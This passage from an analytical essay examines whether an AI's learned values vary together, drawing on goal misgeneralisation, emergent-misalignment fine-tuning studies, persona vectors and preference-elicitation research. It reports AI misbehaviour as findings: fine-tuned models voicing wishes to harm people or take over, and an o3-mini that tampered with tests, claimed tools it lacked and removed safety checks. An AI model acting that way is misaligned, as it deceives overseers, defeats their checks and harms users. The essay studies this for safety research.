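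In the discussion of their essay, Matthew Barnett agreed that a uniform distribution over goals was a bad model, but thought it was too early to be so confident about future systems. Carlsmith defended a looser version of the argument. Suppose we know only that Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith thinks we should give a high probability to Bob having eaten Chinese food. He thinks that probability shouldn't change much if we learn that Bob chose golf last week, even though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. He also asked what the critics would use instead of indifference when one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we have no clues.

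Counting restaurants makes a Chinese meal 91% likely, while counting cuisines makes it 33% likely. The first figure seems better because restaurants stay open by attracting customers, so their number is evidence of what people in the city like to eat. The number of outcomes in a model of an agent's choice is not evidence of what the agent wants, because it depends on how finely the modeller divides them. Thorstad's Dreamland, for example, has many states because he described it that way. Carlsmith's question about the murderer is harder to answer, and it shows that some even-handed reasoning makes sense when we have a natural division and no other evidence. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh a count.

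Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had made a basic mathematical mistake about simplicity. A later commenter on the essay explained the corrected argument by counting the strings of bits that specify a system. A simple specification leaves many bits free to take any value. If strings are 30 bits long, a rule that needs 10 bits appears in 2²⁰ of them, and a rule that needs 20 bits appears in 2¹⁰. Giving every string equal weight makes the simpler rule 1,024 times as likely. This count predicts that networks will learn to add. The commenter still thought it supported the worry about goals, because an arbitrary goal can also be simple to specify.

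Another participant doubted that counting possibilities was still useful once some were much more probable than others. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 60%.

The corrected argument favours drawing random weights for features rather than random values for outcomes. Suppose each number takes eight bits. Separate values for 1,000 outcomes take 8,000 bits, while weights for two features take 16, plus the bits needed to describe the features. Unless the features are very complicated, giving strings equal probability makes a utility function based on them far more probable than a typical list of unrelated values.

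The dispute resumed in the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. A commenter argued that goals friendly to humans would be rare under almost any way of dividing the possibilities, unless someone built in very specific information. The post's author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, the author suggested, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The author was also reluctant to express deep ignorance as a single probability. Someone who shares that reluctance could use several draws and report the range of results. For example, when nine later prizes are alike, the chance that an agent passes up the first would lie between 50% and 90%.

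### Features nobody has thought of

A better defence of treating outcomes separately starts from Gallow's remark that an artificial agent might want "something too cognitively alien to be described in English". If so, two worlds that look alike to us might differ in the respect that matters to the agent. An observer who doesn't know which features matter to it might therefore decline to treat any two outcomes as more alike than any other two.

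This reasoning supports exchangeability at most. Suppose there are four outcomes, and some alien feature divides them into two pairs. The agent gives both members of a pair the same value, and the two values are independent normal draws. We don't know the pairing, so we consider all three equally likely. The agent can take a, take b, or take a 50/50 lottery between c and d. If a is paired with b, the lottery is best half the time. Under the other two pairings, it is worth the average of a and b, so it is never the unique best. Its overall chance of being the unique best is 1/6, or about 17%. If all four values were independent, that chance would be 30%. Our prediction changes because we believe some outcomes are alike, even though we don't know which.

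Independence requires the observer to be more deeply ignorant. Any set of outcomes defines a property, that of belonging to the set. If the agent likes the outcomes with one property and dislikes the rest, and every property is equally likely to be that one, then the agent likes each outcome with probability one half, independently of the others. Any two outcomes also agree on exactly half of these properties, in that they both have the property or both lack it, so no pair is more alike than any other. The physicist Satosi Watanabe named this result the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count a duckling resembles a swan as much as it resembles another duckling.

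With 1,000 outcomes there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such properties, and fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of them can be described in 100 bits or less. Nearly all the rest are in effect arbitrary lists of outcomes. An alien feature could be unfamiliar to us and still be nothing like an arbitrary list. It might be a pattern in a magnetic field that no human has noticed, and two worlds that differ only in the position of one atom would usually both have it or both lack it.

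An agent also couldn't store a separate value for each outcome, because three hundred yes-or-no facts distinguish about 2 × 10⁹⁰ outcomes, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. It would have to calculate values from the outcomes' descriptions. These values could still look independent, because a short program can turn a description into a number that seems random, as the hash functions used in computer security do. An agent that valued outcomes this way would care intensely about differences of a single atom. Ignorance of an agent's desires doesn't let us exclude this possibility, but we would need some reason to expect such an agent, such as a fact about how it acquired its desires.

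## Does training make an AI system's values vary together?

Experiments on language models suggest that training makes their values vary together, at least as far as their answers show what they value. When researchers train a model to give bad answers of one kind, its answers to quite different questions often get worse too. The decline tends to be larger when the model represents those questions similarly to the training examples. Independent values would not produce this pattern. It is less clear that the answers reveal desires, or that people would recognise the features involved.

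### What would count as evidence

Independence is a claim about how values vary across the agents that training might produce, so the values of a single agent can't settle it. Suppose training run r gives outcome x the value

u_r(x) = m(x) + d_r(x)

where m(x) is the average over all possible runs and d_r(x) is this run's deviation from it. Independence concerns only the deviations. If every run produces an agent that likes honesty and dislikes harm, each agent's values will look orderly, but all of that order could come from m(x), with deviations that are unrelated to one another. Orderly values in one agent therefore count against Gallow's assumptions of a common mean and independence taken together, without showing which of them is false.

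One way to test independence is to repeat the training with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. If the runs that value one outcome unusually highly also tend to value another unusually highly, the two values are correlated. Another way is to change the training in one area and see whether values elsewhere move. Suppose such a change raises the value of x by a and that of y by b, and an observer gives probability p to the developer having made it. If nothing else depends on the change, it adds

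p(1 − p) · ab

to the covariance of the two values. With p = 1/2, this is ab/4.

Almost any further training can change a model's behaviour, so these experiments need a control, such as a model trained on good answers to the same questions. They also need to show that some values move together more than others, since a shift that raises every value equally doesn't affect choices.

### Why a network should value similar outcomes alike

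Consider a simple network that reads a description of an outcome and returns a score. Each of its hidden units computes a number h from the description, and the score is a weighted sum of these numbers:

u(x) = b + W₁h₁(x) + W₂h₂(x) + …

The network uses the same weights for every outcome, so its hidden units work as features. Drawing all the network's parameters at random gives a feature-based draw in which the features are random too. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, give the covariance as

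Cov(u(x), u(y)) = σ_b² + σ_w² · E[h(x)h(y)]

Here σ_b² is the variance of the constant b, σ_w² sets the variance of the weights, and E[h(x)h(y)] is the average product of a hidden unit's responses to the two descriptions. As the number of hidden units grows, the scores approach a Gaussian process, the kind of joint normal distribution that Gillen proposed for an agent's desires. Neal derived this in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer. Lee and colleagues extended the result to deeper networks, and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved convergence under broad conditions.

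For example, suppose that 100 yes-or-no facts, coded as +1 or −1, describe each outcome, and that the network has one very wide hidden layer, whose units pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose also that all the network's constants are zero. The values of two outcomes then have a correlation of 0.83 if the outcomes differ in 10 facts and 0.32 if they differ in 50. Under an outcome-based draw, both correlations would be zero.

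These correlations arise because the network produces every score through the same output. Lee and colleagues show that if a network has several outputs, the values of those outputs are independent in the limit of infinite width, even though they share hidden units. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, in that limit, training one network with two outputs is equivalent to training two separate networks. A system with a separate output for each outcome could therefore have independent values. But it would need as many outputs as there are outcomes, which is no more feasible than storing a separate value for each.

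A Gaussian process also predicts what training on one outcome should do to others. If all values have mean zero and we learn that x has value v, the expected value of y changes from zero to

v · Cov(u(x), u(y)) / Var(u(x))

If training resembles learning in this sense, teaching a network to score one outcome highly should also raise its scores for outcomes it represents similarly and barely change its scores for unrelated ones.

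Networks also favour simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that read seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible tables of answers. If each combination describes an outcome and "yes" means the outcome is good, tossing a separate coin for each outcome makes every table equally likely. But randomly initialised networks produced simple tables far more often than complex ones. In one type of network, the probability of a given table with complexity K fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, which offset the exponential growth in the number of tables as K increases.

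This preference persisted through training. Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ tables fit the training examples perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better when the correct answers followed a simple pattern. Starting from larger random weights weakened the preference for simplicity, and performance on simple patterns fell sharply.

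The result counts against desires that work like a hash function, which would assign unrelated values to nearly identical outcomes. Mingard and colleagues measured a table's complexity by how much a standard compression method can shorten it. Such a method can barely shorten a table filled in by a hash function, so the table counts as complex. Networks of this kind would therefore seldom express such desires.

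Going from these networks to the desires of an AI system is a large step. Mingard and colleagues tested only small networks, on yes-or-no functions and simple image tasks, and they think that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from other biases introduced by the training process. A language model also produces text rather than scoring outcomes directly. The theory gives a reason to expect correlated values, but it doesn't predict which outcomes a trained system will represent as similar.

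### From video games to language models

Early evidence about how learned goals carry over to new situations came from simple games. Langosco and colleagues (2022) used the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent does well in training but competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. In one of their experiments, which Thorstad describes, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When the researchers put it in levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Shah and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to harvest trees where trees were abundant. In a new environment, it chopped them down as fast as it could, causing deforestation.

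As in CoinRun, the agents responded to something the new environment shared with the old one, which we would not expect if their values were drawn exchangeably. But the examples are mostly evidence about average values. If every training run produced an agent with the same liking for keys, keys would affect m(x) but add nothing to the covariance between runs.

Thorstad doubts that such failures will be as common or as severe in language models, because these models learn from text about nearly every area of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it explained why this would be a mistake. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused on moral grounds.

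Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a small amount of further training, called fine-tuning, could change how a model answered moral questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the resulting model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was public found it highly unexpected.

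This differs from the games because the training examples were themselves bad. But it shows that training can have effects beyond the subject of the examples, even in a system with broad knowledge.

### How far the effect spreads

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice on eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers with three random seeds and graded its responses to 44 prompts about other matters. Every set of incorrect answers made the model misaligned, and no set of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting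 a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for incorrect answers. This too produced misalignment, even though a reward carries much less information than a full answer to imitate. They take this as a sign that training can easily produce a general form of misbehaviour that the model may already represent.

If we don't know whether a developer trained a model on the good or the bad car advice, we should therefore expect its answers about money and its answers about power to be good or bad together. By the formula above, the choice of training data gives these answers a positive covariance.

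The strength of the effect depends heavily on the model and the test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20% of answers in the original study were misaligned on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, but 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each on secure and insecure code with two random seeds. In their test, the model had to complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one that begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them". Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds, and three more did with one seed.

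The two that did so consistently were among the largest, each with over 200 billion parameters. But all 12 models became misaligned when trained on medical data. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between reckless medical advice and test questions about safety and harm. How strongly two kinds of behaviour vary together thus depends on how closely they are related, as we would expect if desires were drawn over features.

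Their results also let us check whether two kinds of failure occur together across runs. Of about 25 combinations of model and seed trained on insecure code, 7 showed significant misalignment, 13 showed a significant loss of truthfulness on a separate test, and 5 showed both. If the failures were unrelated, we would expect between three and four to show both, so the overlap is only slightly larger than chance would produce. Counting significant results is a crude way to measure correlation, but this is a reason not to assume that all bad behaviour varies together.

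### One shared direction or several?

A network represents its input at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. We can think of such a list as a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers have found directions in that space that correspond to concepts or traits. If fine-tuning moves a model along a single direction, the change in its behaviour on question x in run r might be

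change_r(x) = s_r · g(x)

where s_r is how far the run moves the model and g(x) is how sensitive its answer to x is to that movement. The covariance between the changes on two questions is then Var(s) · g(x)g(y). This is a feature-based draw with one feature and a random weight.

Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions of this kind, which they called persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it expresses the trait and when it doesn't. Developers can use it to monitor or suppress the trait. Chen and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning moves models along such vectors.

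Wang and colleagues searched for directions without choosing traits beforehand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large set, here 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on incorrect answers, then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour.

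The most effective feature was the "toxic persona", which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many characters from its original training text, and that making a malicious or careless one more prominent is an easy way to produce the incorrect answers in the fine-tuning data, but such a character misbehaves on other subjects too.

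Wang and colleagues found that training on different sets of bad answers produced different patterns of misbehaviour, whereas a single direction would produce the same pattern each time, differing only in strength. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on incorrect advice more often gave harmful advice. Models trained on subtly incorrect answers were less likely to recommend illegal acts than those trained on obviously incorrect ones. Several of the other influential features concerned sarcasm, and different training data activated different combinations of them.

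Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained on different harmful data converge on very similar directions of misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this holds for some kinds of data but not others. They measured the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

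| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

If misaligned models share a direction, removing it from any of them should improve that model's behaviour. Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice, and removing the direction found in that version reduced the rate to 1.3%. When Li and colleagues instead removed the direction they had found in the insecure-code version, the rate rose to 15.3%.

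One group of researchers proposes that misbehaviour learned in fine-tuning spreads more to prompts whose activations are closer to those of the training data. For each set of training data, they averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts and measured how far 822 questions from real users lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the closer questions tended to receive more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

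The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at similar distances before calculating it and used the layer of the network that gave the best result. For the advice data, the closer questions were also more open-ended, which gave the models more opportunity to misbehave, but open-endedness did not explain the result for insecure code.

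Li and colleagues present their findings as evidence against a general direction of misalignment, but the findings don't support independent values either. They fit values drawn at random over many features, where the values of two outcomes vary together to the extent that the model represents the outcomes alike. The Gaussian process predicted the same pattern, since training on one outcome should affect others in proportion to their covariance with it.

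*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also suggests that different behaviours share some features but not all. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then strengthened a direction for honesty found in the original model. Depending on the method, the honesty score rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, well above its original level, while the rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% or 20.8%. Strengthening the honesty direction changed both behaviours, but much of the misalignment depended on something else.

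### When the effect stays narrow

In the experiments on insecure code, models usually learned to write flawed code before their other behaviour changed. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, this copy had learned at least 90% of the task. One version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% after 8 of 40 steps. With medical data, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no model learned 90% of the task without it.

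Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to keep the effects of training on risky financial advice narrow by changing the learning-rate schedule. No schedule they tried produced a model that fitted the training data equally well with much less misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had already found that models learn general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. Together with the medical result, this suggests that bad behaviour is hardest to confine when the training examples resemble the test questions.

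Sometimes the effect spreads only to similar behaviour. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks by tampering with the tests that checked its code. It gave no misaligned answers on their main set of 44 prompts. But compared with a version that didn't cheat, it more often claimed to have used tools it lacked and more often removed safety checks that slowed its work.

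Reversing the training also affects broad and narrow changes differently. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. After 35 steps, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct code instead reduced general misalignment slightly more and left the model less likely to write insecure code. So the health advice, though unrelated to code, removed most of the general misalignment but less of the tendency to write insecure code. In the mixed model, the general misalignment would belong to the shared features and the tendency to write insecure code to the residual.

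### Are these changes in desire?

These experiments mostly measure a model's answers, which could change even if its values did not. A model might give reckless advice because it now expects users to enjoy it, or because it is playing a sarcastic character. The second explanation is plausible for some of the answers because the sarcasm features influence them. Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility that fine-tuning makes a model lose some of the safe habits it learned earlier.

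Choices also depend on beliefs. If fine-tuning changes one belief that affects many answers, those answers will vary together even if the utilities are independent. Covariance in behaviour is therefore weaker evidence that utilities vary together than covariance in choices between outcomes would be if the agent's beliefs about those outcomes stayed fixed.

The objection is weaker if desires just summarise how a system tends to behave, as Belrose and Pope suggest. On their view, there may be no hidden utility function that stays the same while behaviour changes across many subjects. Even if there is one, predicting whether a system will seek power requires knowing how its choices vary. Evidence that those choices vary together makes an independent draw a poor way to predict this, whatever causes the correlation.

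Some of the behaviour is also closer to a choice between outcomes than an opinion about bank robbery is. For example, the cheating version of o3-mini removed safety checks to make a program faster, giving up oversight for speed. But Wang and colleagues used constructed scenarios and did not measure how much speed the model would accept in return for less oversight. A stronger test would be to train many systems separately and ask each to choose repeatedly between the same pairs of outcomes.

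It would also vary the original training. Nearly all the experiments make small changes to a finished language model, so they show how values might vary around that model. They provide much less evidence about how values would differ between systems trained from scratch.

### Do the features match human categories?

Some of these directions partly match traits that people would recognise. People would recognise the toxic persona as a kind of character, and the honesty direction affected a test designed to measure honesty. But Li and colleagues found that the form of the training data matters as well as its meaning. When they rewrote bad medical advice and odd artistic preferences as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. An observer who described the examples only as "harmful medical advice"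 would have missed this difference.

Even tiny changes to a question can affect how harmful a model's answers are. Li and colleagues added random fragments of text to eight questions, making 200 versions of each, and asked fine-tuned models to answer each version 30 times. For the four models they report, the typical spread in average harmfulness between versions of the same question was 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. If we list only features that a person would use to describe a question, nearly all of this variation belongs to the residual.

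Part of the effect of the added fragments is still predictable from the model's own features, although distance from the training data explained almost none of it. Li and colleagues used the 822 user questions to find the direction in the original model's activations that best predicted harmful answers after fine-tuning. In three models, positions along this direction correlated with the harmfulness of answers to the altered questions, with coefficients between 0.53 and 0.75. A residual that looks independent to a person may therefore reflect a shared feature in the network's activations.

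This lets an observer choose features without relying entirely on human categories. Before fine-tuning a model, a developer can measure which questions the model represents similarly and expect its answers to those questions to change together. Zhang and colleagues tested a related method and predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. The rest depended partly on the training data, since the same model scored differently on the same questions after training on different subjects.

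## What do the measured preferences of language models show?

Language models choose between described outcomes consistently enough that researchers can summarise their choices with a utility function, and features that many outcomes share predict much of that function. This counts against the idea that models value each outcome without regard to its similarity to others. But wording and context also affect the choices, and studies so far haven't measured how the values of different outcomes vary together across independently trained systems.

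### From choices to utilities

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually asking each question ten times, to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program selected the most informative pairs, mainly those whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. The main experiments covered 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

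To turn the choices into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of each outcome fluctuates from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the fluctuations of the two outcomes are independent, then

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

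where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the chooser picks x 76% of the time. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices, and μ(x) then serves as the utility of x.

The independence assumed here concerns the noise in one model's answers, whereas Gallow's concerns the values an observer thinks various agents might have. The Thurstonian model can give similar outcomes similar means or very different ones.

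The independence assumption can still distort the results. Suppose the mean utilities of 100 and 101 paperclips are 0.1 apart, and both variances are 1. With independent noise, the model would choose the larger number 53% of the time. But anything that temporarily makes 100 paperclips more attractive probably does the same for 101. If the two fluctuations have a correlation of 0.99, they nearly cancel in the comparison, and the model chooses the larger number 76% of the time. To reproduce that figure with independent noise and the same variances, the means would have to be 1.0 apart, ten times the true gap.

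### Why a good fit doesn't settle the question

Larger models gave more coherent answers. A preference cycle occurs when a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples, but Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, including policies and numbers of lives saved. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of choices on comparisons they had not used for fitting.

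These results show that the models have fairly stable rankings, but either kind of random draw would produce those too. An agent with 500 independent random values would have no cycles in its preferences, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. Predicting new comparisons doesn't distinguish the draws either if the outcomes have already appeared in other comparisons. A better test is to predict the values of outcomes left out of the fitting.

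### Reading utilities from a network's activity

A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations. If h(x) is the list of activations when the network reads a description of x, the predicted utility is

û(x) = w·h(x) + b

Apart from the constant b, this is the formula for a feature-based utility, with activations as the features. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on single outcomes and found that, as models grew, the probes' accuracy approached that of the separately fitted utilities. Ren and colleagues (2026) applied the method to conversations that models were told they had taken part in. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of that work, the probes predicted 82.9% of preferences in 12 open models, while utilities fitted directly to the choices predicted 84.6%.

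A network can have thousands of activations per layer. With more activations than outcomes, a probe can usually match any set of values on its training data, even random ones, so it needs to be judged on new outcomes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They trained a probe on 4,000 tasks and tested it on 1,000 others. In a harder version, the test tasks came from a topic left out of the probe's training.

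| Model | Correlation on new tasks | Correlation on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance explained. On new topics, this is about 70% for Gemma and 76% for Qwen.

A probe could succeed even if similar tasks did not have similar values. A network might calculate an unrelated number for each task, as a hash function does, and store it in its activations, where the probe could read it. Gilg and colleagues ran a control that helps rule this out. They trained another probe on the activations of a separate network, which represents the content of a text but has no access to Gemma's preferences. This probe predicted utilities less accurately than the one trained on Gemma's own activations, but both rated harmless tasks above harmful ones. If Gemma's values worked like a hash function, the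 content of a task would not help predict them.

The direction the probe found also influences choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations on the text of the first task and subtracted it on the text of the second. Depending on the sign and strength of the change, Gemma chose the first task from 1% to 99% of the time.

A successful readout therefore supports the form of the feature-based model, in which utility is a weighted sum of features that outcomes share. But each trained network provides only one set of weights, and to calculate how the values of two outcomes covary, an observer also needs to know how the weights would differ in other training runs. A readout also doesn't show that the features are few or recognisable to people, since one direction can combine thousands of activations.

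### Do different models have similar preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models are more alike, and suggested that this comes from overlapping training data. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models from ten developers and had each one carry out the task it chose. They ranked ten categories of question by how often each model chose them, and the typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79. The correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6 for work tasks from nine industries, and some pairs of models showed almost no agreement.

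In the earlier notation, m(x) is an outcome's average value over training runs and d_r(x) is one run's deviation from it. Let M be the variance of m(x) across outcomes, and D the variance of the deviations. If the deviations of different models are unrelated, the correlation between two models' utilities is

M / (M + D)

By this rough measure, deviations account for about 20% of the variance in preferences over question categories and 40% to 50% of the variance in preferences over industries. The figures for individual questions could be higher, because averaging the questions in a category removes much of what is specific to each one.

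Such agreement is evidence against giving every outcome the same mean, as Gallow does, at least for models trained in similar ways. It is not evidence about whether the deviations are independent.

Shared training data also limits what we can infer about other systems from agreement among the models. Suppose a body of text used by every developer makes all 20 models dislike real estate. That dislike becomes part of the average m(x), but different text might have produced the opposite attitude, so in this respect the 20 models are closer to one independent draw than to 20.

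Some of the shared preferences follow recognisable features. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues labelled questions on 15 dimensions and estimated the effect of each while holding the others fixed. Their estimates imply that, given two otherwise similar questions, models would choose the one whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome only about 14% of the time. The labels are uncertain, because the models that assigned them agreed only moderately with each other.

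Power is another such feature. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. As model size increased, preferences shifted against outcomes that gave the model coercive power, meaning power that relies on physical force. Models of all sizes moderately preferred outcomes that gave them other kinds of power. If the average weights on these features differ from zero, sign symmetry fails, and we can no longer guarantee that any two acts are equally likely to be the better one.

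### Rewording, order and context

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on how the questions were asked. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the question after long extracts of computer code. The utilities remained highly correlated across all these changes.

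Other studies found much less stability. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked models to choose between baby names, numbers or fictional cities. For each kind, every model compared 200 pairs in both orders under 50 paraphrases of the question, a total of 20,000 comparisons. All five models preferred larger numbers, choosing them 70% to 79% of the time. But some preferences appeared under one wording and vanished under another, often for no obvious reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also found that models' answers to survey questions about values varied greatly when researchers reversed the order of the options or changed the response format.

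The difference in stakes explains part of this disagreement. Suppose a new wording shifts the gap between two utilities by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. A gap of 0.2 changes sign 34% of the time, while a gap of 2 almost never does. Most choices between two baby names are probably close, whereas the outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study range from a gift of $10 to an asteroid impact. Mazeika and colleagues also argue that a model that always answers "A" may be indifferent. Averaging over both orders of the options improved the fit of their utilities.

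Changes of context are harder to interpret, because they may change the outcome itself. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a choice between a standard and a premium product. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when cues suggested pleasure as when they suggested practicality. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. People respond to such cues too, and a treat is arguably a different outcome from a routine purchase.

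Telling a model to play a character can change its preferences altogether. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma an evil persona, its utilities correlated at −0.15 with its usual ones. The probe trained on its usual preferences still predicted the evil persona's utilities slightly (a correlation of 0.24), and adding the probe's direction to the activations still controlled the persona's choices. The personas thus seem to share part of the machinery for evaluating tasks, even when their evaluations differ.

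### Do the utilities predict what models do?

In a free-form test, Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in a virtual environment and their choice of conversation topics. The correlations were reliable but stronger in some models than in others, and changes to the set-up affected the responses. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, a summary of the work by Ren and colleagues, reports that models try to end experiences they disprefer when they can.

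All of these behaviours are choices between options. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would also work harder for an outcome it preferred. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised for each entry compared 8,400 pairs. The table shows how often they preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome.

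| First condition | Second condition | First entry preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61% |
| Urged to do well | Not urged | 77% |
| Win funds a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 41% |

The 51% is indistinguishable from chance. The third row shows that the models could have written better entries, so the preferred outcomes didn't motivate them to do so. The models might have doubted that any sponsor existed, but that would make it harder to explain why they wrote worse entries for harmful causes, unless the mere mention of harm was enough to lower the quality.

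The result matters for instrumental convergence, which is about agents that choose actions for their consequences. An expected utility maximiser that believed the offer, and could improve its chance of winning without giving up anything it valued, would write a better entry for the outcome it preferred. The fitted utilities predict which outcome a model will select when asked, but this experiment provides no evidence that they function as goals.

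### Are the values of bundles additive?

Most studies that estimate the effects of features assume that those effects are additive. In Blumer and colleagues' model, for instance, each feature multiplies a name's odds of being chosen by a fixed factor, whatever other features the name has.

Evidence on the assumption is limited. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), a model simulated bidders and stated the value of a bundle as researchers added items one at a time. The values rose with each addition, but they could do so even if each item added less than the one before, as in 1, 1.5 and 1.7. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether models' numerical judgments could come from one stable utility function in which an extra dollar always adds the same amount. They could not, as the title indicates, but the failure could reflect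 unstable answers as much as an interaction between money and goods.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of N units of a good often closely follows the curve

u(N) = a · ln(N) + b

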